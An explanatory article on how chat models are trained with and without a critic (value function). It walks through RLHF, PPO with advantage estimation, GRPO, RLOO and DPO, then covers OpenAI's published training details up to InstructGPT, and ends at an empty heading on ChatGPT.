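# Whether ChatGPT-style language models are trained with a critic

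## What a critic is, and what it is not

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. When used with a chat model, it reads a half-written answer and predicts the score that the finished answer will earn. Some developers train chat models with such a network and others do not. The difference is of interest beyond engineering because AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, plans its moves using a network of the same type. A reader might therefore treat the presence or absence of a critic in ChatGPT's training as evidence about whether ChatGPT has learned to plan. Judging that inference requires first defining "critic", because AI researchers use the word for several different things.

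### From predicting text to earning reward

A chat model starts out as a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer adjusts the network to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the network to predict those answers.

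Reinforcement learning comes next. The network writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this sequence for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI fitted a second network to those rankings and used its scores as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

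The terms of reinforcement learning were developed for robots and games and need some adapting to text. An agent in a given state takes an action and may receive a reward. For a chat model, *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The policy is whatever chooses the action, in this case the language model being trained. Reward is scarce; for example, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) scored only the complete summary. With this kind of scoring, a 300-token answer is 300 actions followed by one score, which does not by itself show which actions helped.

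The value function is the standard tool for this difficulty. The value of a state is the reward that the policy can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ total reward from state s to the end of the answer | the current policy does the writing ]

The average covers all the ways the current policy might complete the text. If the only reward is a score for the finished answer, one could estimate V(s) by stopping the model halfway, letting it finish the answer a thousand times, and averaging the scores. A critic is a network trained to estimate that average without the thousand completions. It is also called a "value function" or "value network".

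Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty from the reward at each token for diverging from the supervised model, so their critic had to predict the final score minus the penalties still to come.

The term "critic" comes from actor-critic algorithms, which are older than chat models. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C)* defines them as algorithms in which an actor learns a policy while a critic learns a value function, and the critic's estimates supply the signal that reinforces the actor. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, is normally an actor-critic method. GRPO, a more recent alternative, drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt.

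### The critic and the reward model

People most often confuse the critic with the reward model, the network that scores finished answers, and the two have nearly identical architectures. Ouyang and colleagues built both from the GPT-3 design by replacing the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. When that number is a value estimate, the layer is called a value head. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a survey from ETH Zurich, notes one small difference: the reward model applies its output layer only to the final token, while the critic applies its own to every token. The critic often starts as a copy of the reward model. Both OpenAI papers started it that way, and NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by RLHF*, a tutorial for the company's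 training software, recommends doing so to make the critic's feedback useful from early on.

A reward model is trained on human preferences, while a critic is trained on rewards and only indirectly on human judgments. Given a prompt x and two answers a and b, training pushes the reward model towards scores r for which σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) matches the probability that a human prefers a, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To train the critic, the algorithm compares its prediction at each token with a target computed from the rewards a batch of answers received, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference. The critic therefore learns to predict how the reward model will score answers from one particular language model.

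For example, a prompt might ask how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. For simplicity, a correct finished answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The critic's values below are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| "From 14:40 to 17:00 is 2 hours 20 minutes, and" | no score yet | 0.9 |
| "From 14:40 to 17:00 is 3 hours 20 minutes, and" | no score yet | 0.2 |
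| "From 14:40 to 17:00 is 2 hours 20 minutes, and 15 more makes 2 hours 35 minutes." | 1 | nothing left to predict |

The reward model could score the unfinished sentence, since the network accepts any text. But it was trained on comparisons between complete answers, so the score would be a grade for an answer that breaks off in the middle, not a forecast of the finished answer's grade.

The value in the middle row is 0.2 because this imagined policy corrects its slip in one completion out of five. If further training raises that to one in two, the right value for the same text becomes 0.5, even though the reward model's score for any finished answer stays the same. The critic's predictions would therefore go out of date if it were not trained along with the policy. Besta and colleagues explain that developers normally keep updating the critic during this stage for this reason, while holding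 the reward model fixed to give the policy a stationary target.

The reward model is usually fixed during training while the critic is constantly updated, but there are exceptions to both. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a developer can collect new comparisons on the latest policy, train a new reward model and repeat the process, so the reward model is fixed only within a round. Huang and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a critic in advance and then froze it. They argue that training a critic alongside the policy is redundant because all the information about preferences is already in the data used to train the reward model. That is right about preferences, but an ordinary critic also learns how the current policy tends to continue from a given point, which the preference data does not contain. Huang and colleagues address this by giving their frozen model samples of the policy's other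 answers as an extra input, and their formal proof assumes that the model's estimates are already close to the current policy's true values. Their frozen model is still a critic because it estimates the reward to come from an unfinished answer, and the definition does not require constant updating.

The reward model provides the goal of training, so without its reward there is nothing to train towards. Removing the critic leaves that goal unchanged, but the algorithm then needs another way to judge whether a given score was better or worse than expected.

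### Other things that go by the name or do a similar job

In June 2024 OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a language model that takes a question and a complete answer, usually computer code, and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It has nothing to do with value functions. In the paper's example, the answer is a function meant to keep users inside a safe directory, and CriticGPT explains that the function relies on an insecure check, which users could get around with symbolic links or a similarly named folder. The human trainers who rate ChatGPT's answers read these comments. On naturally occurring errors, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

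In the terms used here, CriticGPT is a policy. McAleese and colleagues sampled critiques, had contractors rate them, fitted a reward model to the ratings and optimized the critique-writer against it with PPO. A statement that OpenAI uses critics in making ChatGPT may therefore refer to models that write critiques. OpenAI's announcement said it was beginning to use such models in its labeling work, where they would influence the human ratings and, through those, the reward model. Whether ChatGPT's own training also involves a value function is a separate question. The usage has spread beyond OpenAI. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, train what they call a critic model to write feedback that helps a second, fixed model repair its code.

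A developer can also use an existing language model to grade each answer, and use the grade as the reward, instead of fitting a reward model to human rankings. Besta and colleagues class this as a direct form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The grader takes the place of the reward model, not the critic, however large it is or elaborate its reasoning, because it judges what the policy has written and does not predict what the policy will write next. The same is true of the automatic checkers now common in mathematics and programming, which compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. A system with a checker may have no reward model and still have a critic, which predicts whether the answer will pass.

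Process reward models come closest to being critics. An ordinary, or "outcome", reward model gives one score to a completed answer, while a process reward model scores the intermediate reasoning steps. Like a critic, it therefore produces numbers before the answer is complete. Its score rates a step already taken and is part of the reward that the policy is trained to increase. In the train example, it would give "3 hours 20 minutes" a low score because the figure is wrong. If the policy then corrects the figure, that low score stays the same, but the critic's estimate rises back towards 0.9 because a good result is again likely. A system can use both, in which case the critic predicts the sum of the step scores still to come.

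In one case, a process reward model estimates the same thing as a critic. If a developer labels each step by how often completions from that point turn out right, a model trained on those labels estimates a value in the sense of the formula above, at least for the policy that wrote the completions. For such a model, it is more useful to know how the developer obtained the labels and where the output is used than what the model is called.

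### Four questions in place of one

The question "Is ChatGPT trained with a critic?" combines four separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same model.

1. Did the developer use a critic in training? This concerns an explicit critic, a component trained to output value estimates. It is a fact about the training run, and the developer's papers or code can settle it.

2. Did the critic share the policy's network? A value head can sit on the policy itself, so that one network outputs both token probabilities and a value. It can also sit on a separate network. Stiennon and colleagues chose complete separation, because updates to a shared value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

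3. Is the critic part of the deployed model? Writing an answer takes only the policy, so a developer can discard the critic once training ends. Huang and colleagues mention research systems that do the opposite and use a value function to steer the choice of tokens while the model writes, which makes each answer more expensive to produce.

4. Does the policy carry value information of its own? Somewhere in its internal state a language model may register that an answer is going well or badly, though nobody gave it an output for saying so. Training records cannot settle this. It takes measurements inside the trained network.

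A "yes" to the first of these questions implies little about the last. If the critic is a separate network, none of its weights end up in the policy, and it affects the policy only through the updates it helped compute. If the critic and policy share a network, training the value head also changes the layers the policy uses, and those layers stay when the developer removes the head. Training without a critic still pushes the policy toward answers with good final scores, and an internal estimate of how the answer is going might help with that, though whether such estimates form is an empirical question.

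## How a chat model is trained with a critic and without one

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of an answer more probable if the answer scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. PPO uses a critic to estimate the expected score, while GRPO and RLOO calculate it from the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no expected score because it learns from pairs of answers that people have already compared.

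PPO, GRPO and RLOO all estimate a quantity called the policy gradient:

g = E[ sum over tokens of Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the text before token t, aₜ is the token, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives it. Moving the network's weights in the direction ∇ log π makes that token more probable. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the token turned out than the average from sₜ. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The true advantage is unknown, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

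### One round of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designing it for general reinforcement learning rather than chat models and testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes a lot of memory to run on language models. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The settings quoted below come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarization and published their code.

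A round begins with a batch of prompts, 512 in this case. The policy writes an answer to each, and the program records the probability the policy gave each token it chose.

The reward model then scores each finished answer at the marker that ends the text. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that its outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative, whatever the text. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score, so the program assigns it −1.

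Next the program subtracts the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, it is

KL = E[ log π(answer | prompt) − log π_ref(answer | prompt) ]

averaged over answers that the policy writes. It is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the program can charge the penalty token by token:

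rₜ = −β · log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ), plus the reward model's score at the last token

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and 0.4 under the policy receives a penalty of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that the policy has made less likely receives a small bonus, but the total is a penalty on average.

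The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences, so a policy can find answers that score well but are badly written. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues saw this in two runs of their smallest model, where the divergence reached about 50 and 85. The summaries from these runs earned high rewards, but GPT-3.5 judged them better than human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of the policies left out the spaces between words. A better reward model allows a weaker penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that training with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models benefited from lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325.

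The critic now reads the prompt and answer and outputs a value V(sₜ) for the text before each token. From these values the program computes a prediction error for each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

δₜ is the reward for the token plus the critic's discounted prediction after it, minus the critic's prediction before it. It is positive if the result is better than the critic predicted. The prediction after the last token is zero because no reward remains to predict. The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. RLHF normally sets γ to 1 so that a score at the end of a long answer keeps its full weight.

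The prediction error is already a rough estimate of the advantage, but it depends on the critic being right about the next state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding later errors with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate relies on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 0, only the first error counts. At λ = 1 (with γ = 1), each later prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving the reward obtained from that token onward minus V(sₜ). The common setting for RLHF is 0.95, which was also used in the summarization work. Using V(sₜ₊₁) in place of the reward that actually followed is called bootstrapping.

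With the advantages in hand, the program updates the policy. It takes several passes over the same batch (four here), and after the first change of weights the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its recorded one, and maximizes the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token with recorded probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases at 0.08. The minimum covers the case where the update has gone the wrong way. If a good token has dropped to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller, and the full correction still applies.

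Clipping made a large difference on the simulated robots. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. For chat models, which start from a much better policy, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time and that removing it made no meaningful difference. With a single update per batch, clipping often does nothing, as Manning's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* explains. Clipping and the critic are separate parts of PPO, so an algorithm can use one without the other.

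Finally the program updates the critic by regression, changing its weights φ to reduce

L(φ) = average over tokens of ( V(sₜ) − V̂ₜ )²

The target V̂ₜ can be the total reward that followed the token, or the advantage estimate plus the critic's old prediction, Aₜ + V(sₜ). The target stays fixed during the update. If the policy and critic share a network, a combined objective trains both, with a coefficient that balances the critic's loss against the policy's.

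The policy's advantages have to be computed with the critic from before this update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain why with an extreme case. If the critic were first fitted perfectly to the batch, every prediction error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that batch.

### A three-token example

Suppose an answer has three tokens and earns a reward of 1 at the end. The critic predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 before the three tokens, γ is 1, and the KL penalty is left out for simplicity. The prediction errors are

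δ₁ = 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2
δ₂ = 0 + 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3
δ₃ = 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6

Each advantage equals its own error plus λ times the next advantage, so the advantages are easiest to compute from last to first. At λ = 0.95, the third is 0.6, the second is −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the first is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.27, or about 0.46.

| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
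| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The second token shows the effect of λ most clearly. The critic predicted a reward of 0.7 before the token and 0.4 after it, and the finished answer earned 1. At λ = 1 the token gets +0.3, the final reward minus the first prediction, so training makes it more probable. At λ = 0 it gets −0.3, the second prediction minus the first, so training makes it less probable. Either could be right, because the token may have been a mistake from which the answer recovered, or the critic's second prediction may have been too low.

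If the critic's targets are the actual rewards, all three targets equal 1. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.36, and the update raises all three predictions.

### Why a baseline does not change what the policy learns

At λ = 1, the critic's only role is to supply V(sₜ), which the algorithm subtracts from the reward as a baseline. Even a very inaccurate baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, as long as it depends only on the state and not on the token chosen there.

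To prove this, let b(s) be any such baseline. Subtracting it from the reward subtracts b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) from the gradient. The average of that term over the tokens a that the policy might choose is

E[ b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]
= b(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s)
= b(s) · Σₐ ∇ π(a | s)
= b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s)
= b(s) · ∇ 1
= 0

The second step is the average written as a sum over tokens. The third follows because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, so the probabilities cancel. The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The term is therefore zero in every state, and so is its average over all states.

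The probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the average update, but it can greatly change how noisy the updates are. If every answer scored either 100 or 101, an algorithm without a baseline would strongly raise the probability of whatever answer the policy happened to write, and would favor the better answers only after thousands of updates had averaged out. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 would leave the better answers with a reward of 0.5 and the others with -0.5, so the algorithm would raise the probability of the better answers and lower that of the others from the start.

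The proof assumes that the current policy wrote the answers. In PPO this holds exactly only for the first update on each batch.

A baseline may even use information that the policy isn't given. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) give their critics the reference solution to each mathematics problem, which the critics can use to predict whether the policy will succeed. They note that this introduces no bias through the baseline as long as the extra information is independent of the current token, given the text so far.

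### Why bootstrapping can mislead the policy

The proof does not protect λ below 1. The estimate then includes predictions for later states, and those states depend on the token the policy chose. Let e(s) be the critic's error in state s, meaning its prediction minus the true value. Averaged over everything that could follow a given token, the advantage estimate equals the true advantage plus

−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) · E[ e(sₜ₊₁) + γλ · e(sₜ₊₂) + … ]

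The first term is the critic's error about the state before the token. It is the same whichever token the policy chooses, so it acts as a baseline and does not change the average update. The remaining terms can differ between tokens and push the policy toward those that lead to text the critic overrates. These terms are zero if λ is 1 or if the critic is accurate.

In the three-token example, suppose the true value is 0.7 both before and after the second token, so the token's true advantage is zero. The critic correctly predicts 0.7 before the token but wrongly predicts 0.4 after it. At λ = 0, the estimated advantage is always −0.3, and sampling more answers does not correct it. At λ = 1, the estimate is +0.3 in the 70% of cases where the answer succeeds and −0.7 in the other 30%, which averages to zero. At λ = 0.95, the average is −0.015, a twentieth of the critic's error.

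The example also shows why anyone would accept the bias. At λ = 1 the estimates are correct on average, but any single one is well off. At λ = 0 they are steady but wrong. Lowering λ therefore reduces noise but adds bias, and more data can remove only the noise. For their simulated walking robots, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues found that values of λ between about 0.9 and 0.99 worked best. Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ for a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that reward fell with each step down from λ = 1. They attribute this to pretraining, which leaves only a few plausible tokens at each point and so reduces the noise that bootstrapping is meant to control.

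The final score also has less influence on early tokens when the answer is longer. In a 300-token answer with λ = 0.95, its weight in the first token's estimate is 0.95 to the power 299, or about two in ten million. In effect, the early tokens are trained only on the critic's predictions. Wei and colleagues adopt one remedy, which is to bring λ closer to 1 as answers get longer. At one of their settings, the final score keeps a weight of about 0.14 at the first token, however long the answer.

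In practice, the amount of bias depends on how accurate the critic is. To test accuracy separately from the rest of training, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze a policy, trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems, and checked the predictions against the average result of many completions. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied sharply between repeated runs at the same size. Their paper, *Bringing Value Models Back*, argues that a standard critic has to produce its score in a single pass through the network, and that judging a half-finished solution may take more computation than that. It proposes a critic that reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10.

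### GRPO and RLOO: other answers as the baseline

A developer can do without a critic by sampling several answers to each prompt and using their average score as the baseline. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced this method as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires much more memory and computation. The reward model also usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic to be accurate at every earlier token.

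GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives every token in answer i the advantage

A = ( rᵢ − average score of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the three-token answer is one of four, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so all three tokens get +1, and every token of the two failed answers gets −1. (This divides by G when computing the standard deviation. Programs that divide by G − 1 get about 0.87 instead of 1.)

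The rest of GRPO resembles PPO, including the clipped ratio. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the objective instead of the reward, so the penalty acts on the policy directly and does not complicate the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO generally uses far more answers per prompt than PPO because it gets its advantages only by comparing those answers. DeepSeek, for example, sampled 64 answers to each question when it trained its mathematics model. GRPO saves memory by dropping the critic but uses more computation to generate text.

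RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is simpler. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that multiplies the gradient for a whole answer by its reward. RLOO subtracts from that reward the average score of the other answers in the group:

A = rᵢ − average score of the other answers

In the example, this gives every token 1 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about +0.67. Ahmadian and colleagues, then at the company Cohere, applied the method to chat models. They treated the whole answer as one action because only complete answers receive a real reward.

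*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) states the proof's condition that the baseline must be independent of the answer it helps to judge. An average that leaves out the answer's own score meets this condition, because the policy samples the other answers separately. GRPO's average includes the answer's own score, so it does not strictly meet the condition, but the harm is slight. For a group of G answers, subtracting the full average gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, or three quarters of it when G is four, which makes the gradient smaller without changing its direction.

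Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. The division doubles the advantages when 32 of 64 answers are right, and multiplies them by about eight when only one is right. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason. If all the answers score the same, both versions give every token an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

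GRPO in this basic form and RLOO both give every token in an answer the same advantage. In the train journey example from the previous section, the policy writes "3 hours 20 minutes" by mistake and recovers in one case out of five. Suppose the chance of success before the mistake was 0.8. At λ = 0, a critic that estimated both values correctly would give the mistake an advantage of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even in an answer that ended well. Under GRPO or RLOO, the mistake in a successful answer gets the same positive advantage as the correction that followed it.

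A policy trained without a critic can still learn that the slip was a mistake, though it needs more samples. The slip leads to a wrong answer four times out of five. If the other answers in the group average 0.8, RLOO gives the slip +0.2 when the final answer is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, which averages to −0.6, the same as with a critic. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that distinguishes between steps without a critic. It uses a process reward model, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

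### DPO: learning from comparisons directly

DPO removes the critic along with the rest of the reinforcement learning machinery. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a developer can train a policy on human comparisons with a loss as simple as those used in ordinary classification. The method starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence. This goal has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible policy is

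π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

It raises the reference model's probability for answers with high rewards and lowers it for the others. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, so the formula is no use for finding the policy directly. But it can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

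A reward model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. DPO puts the policy under training in place of π_opt and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the human choices. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) ] )

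where σ is the logistic function. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

DPO needs two networks, the policy and the frozen reference model. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy writes no answers during training and there are no unfinished answers whose outcome a critic could predict. DPO also has no separate reward model, although the log ratio in its formula serves as an implicit one. Some researchers also interpret the trained policy as an implicit value function. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a separate reward model and a DPO model on the same comparisons in the same order, and DPO's implicit reward predicted human choices less accurately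 at all three model sizes they tried.

### What remains after training

All these methods produce a policy, and developers normally deploy only the policy, without any value head. The reference model, the reward model and the critic only help to compute updates. Open-source training software also treats the policy separately. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used library, lists the policy, reference, reward and value models as separate inputs and uses the plain name "model" only for the policy, the network to be trained.

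Users interact with the same kind of network whether it was trained with PPO, GRPO, RLOO or DPO. Its outputs do not show which algorithm was used, so the evidence has to come from what developers have disclosed about their training.

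## What OpenAI has published about ChatGPT's training

OpenAI very probably trained the first version of ChatGPT with a critic, which was probably a separate network from ChatGPT. OpenAI published the details of InstructGPT's training, and when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods. The announcement doesn't mention a critic, so this conclusion is a short inference from InstructGPT. OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-4 and its reasoning models are less specific, so they support weaker conclusions.

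### 2019: a value head on the policy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. In the style tasks, training on 5,000 human comparisons was enough for people to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

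*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the reinforcement learning only briefly. OpenAI used PPO2, its implementation of PPO, with γ set to 1 and most other settings left at their defaults. The code released with the paper is more informative. Huang and colleagues rebuilt it in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a Hugging Face blog post, and their version produced nearly the same learning curves as the original. They describe a value head attached to the policy model.

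The released code works only with a smaller model of 124 million parameters, but a later OpenAI paper confirms that the 2019 work in general used one network both to choose the words and to predict the reward. In that paper, Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom worked on both projects, list separating the policy and value networks among their changes to the earlier method.

The value head started with all its weights at zero, so the critic at first predicted a reward of zero for every text. These predictions were right on average, although they did not distinguish promising answers from poor ones. Ziegler and colleagues had shifted and scaled the reward model so that the original model's answers scored zero on average, and the KL penalty was also zero at first because the policy began as a copy of the original model.

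Starting the value head's weights at zero also delayed the critic's effect on the policy, by only one step. In a shared network, the critic's errors reach the lower layers through those weights. Because they start at zero, the critic's first update changes only the value head. From the second update on, training the critic also changes the layers that the policy uses to choose words.

In the summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons while the policy was learning, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. The critic therefore had the added difficulty of predicting a changing reward model's scores for answers from a changing policy. Rescaling the rewards helped keep them comparable from one reward model to the next.

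### 2020: a separate critic

For their work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic a separate network, the same size as the policy, because a shared one could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. At that stage the policy already produces fluent text, but the new value head has not yet learned to predict the reward. Its errors are large, and correcting them in a shared network disturbs layers that were working well.

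In an appendix to their paper, Stiennon and colleagues compare a policy trained with a separate critic to one that shared a network with its critic. The separate critic clearly led to higher reward. The paper shows this result in a graph and gives no numbers in the text.

Both policies in the experiment had a critic, so the result does not show whether using a critic helps, only how a separate critic compares with one that shares the policy's network. The experiment also measured the reward model's scores, not human judgments of the summaries. Some of the improvement may have come from a better starting point, because a separate critic can start as a copy of the reward model and a network shared with the policy cannot. The appendix does not say whether the separate critic in this comparison started that way.

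Using a separate network for the critic takes more memory, but it let Stiennon and colleagues start the critic from the reward model, which had already learned to recognize good summaries. Researchers later found in experiments that starting from the reward model can bias the critic's predictions, because a reward model learns to judge complete answers.

Advantage estimation used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, which gave the critic a large role. The summaries were at most about 48 tokens long. In the advantage estimate for the first token of a 48-token summary, the final score has a weight of 0.95^47, or about 0.09, and the critic's predictions for later tokens have the other 0.91. Errors in those predictions could therefore bias what the policy learned about the opening words of a summary.

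People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this method to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. This gap doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because the smaller model was also the only one of the two that had learned from human comparisons.

### InstructGPT: one critic for policies of every size

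InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They trained all three using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter critic that started as a copy of it.

These sizes show that the critic was separate from the policy. A critic with 6 billion parameters cannot be a value head on a policy with 1.3 billion or 175 billion. The 6-billion-parameter policy was the same size as the critic, but the critic started as the reward model, while the policy started as a model trained to imitate human demonstrations.

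The largest policy was about 29 times the size of its critic. Ouyang and colleagues considered a reward model of 175 billion parameters, which could predict human preferences more accurately. They rejected it partly because its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. It would also have required a critic of the same size, and the two together would have greatly increased the computation needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to policies that were just as good.

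The largest run used a policy and a reference model of 175 billion parameters each, plus a reward model and a critic of 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. Four networks of 175 billion would have totaled 700 billion. Only the policy and the critic change during PPO, so using a 6-billion-parameter critic instead of a 175-billion-parameter one reduced the number of parameters in training from 350 billion to 181 billion.

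Using one critic throughout also made the experiment easier to interpret. If larger policies had been trained with larger critics, better results might have been due to either network.

The critic continued to learn during reinforcement learning, so it was not a frozen copy of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues give its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as 0.000009 for the two smaller policies and 0.000005 for the largest.

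OpenAI also states that it applied no discount when computing advantages for InstructGPT, so γ was 1. Its list of training settings does not include λ. If OpenAI kept the value of 0.95 from the summarization work, the critic mattered even more than it had there, because InstructGPT's answers could be up to 1,000 tokens long. The final score would have had a weight below 1% in the advantage of any token more than 90 places before the end.

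Ouyang and colleagues use the phrase "bandit environment" for the exchange as a whole, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one score. Within the answer, PPO still treated each token as an action, with its own KL penalty and its own prediction from the critic. The phrase could suggest that there was no critic, because in a bandit problem a single action brings an immediate reward and ends the episode, so there are no later states whose value a critic could predict.

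John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, used similar language while at OpenAI. In an interview on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, he discussed WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering a question. He compared question answering to a contextual bandit problem in which the full answer is the action. Later in the interview, he described WebGPT's browsing and writing as one long episode of many tokens. Both descriptions are reasonable, and neither determines whether the training used a critic.

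### ChatGPT: what OpenAI stated and what follows from it

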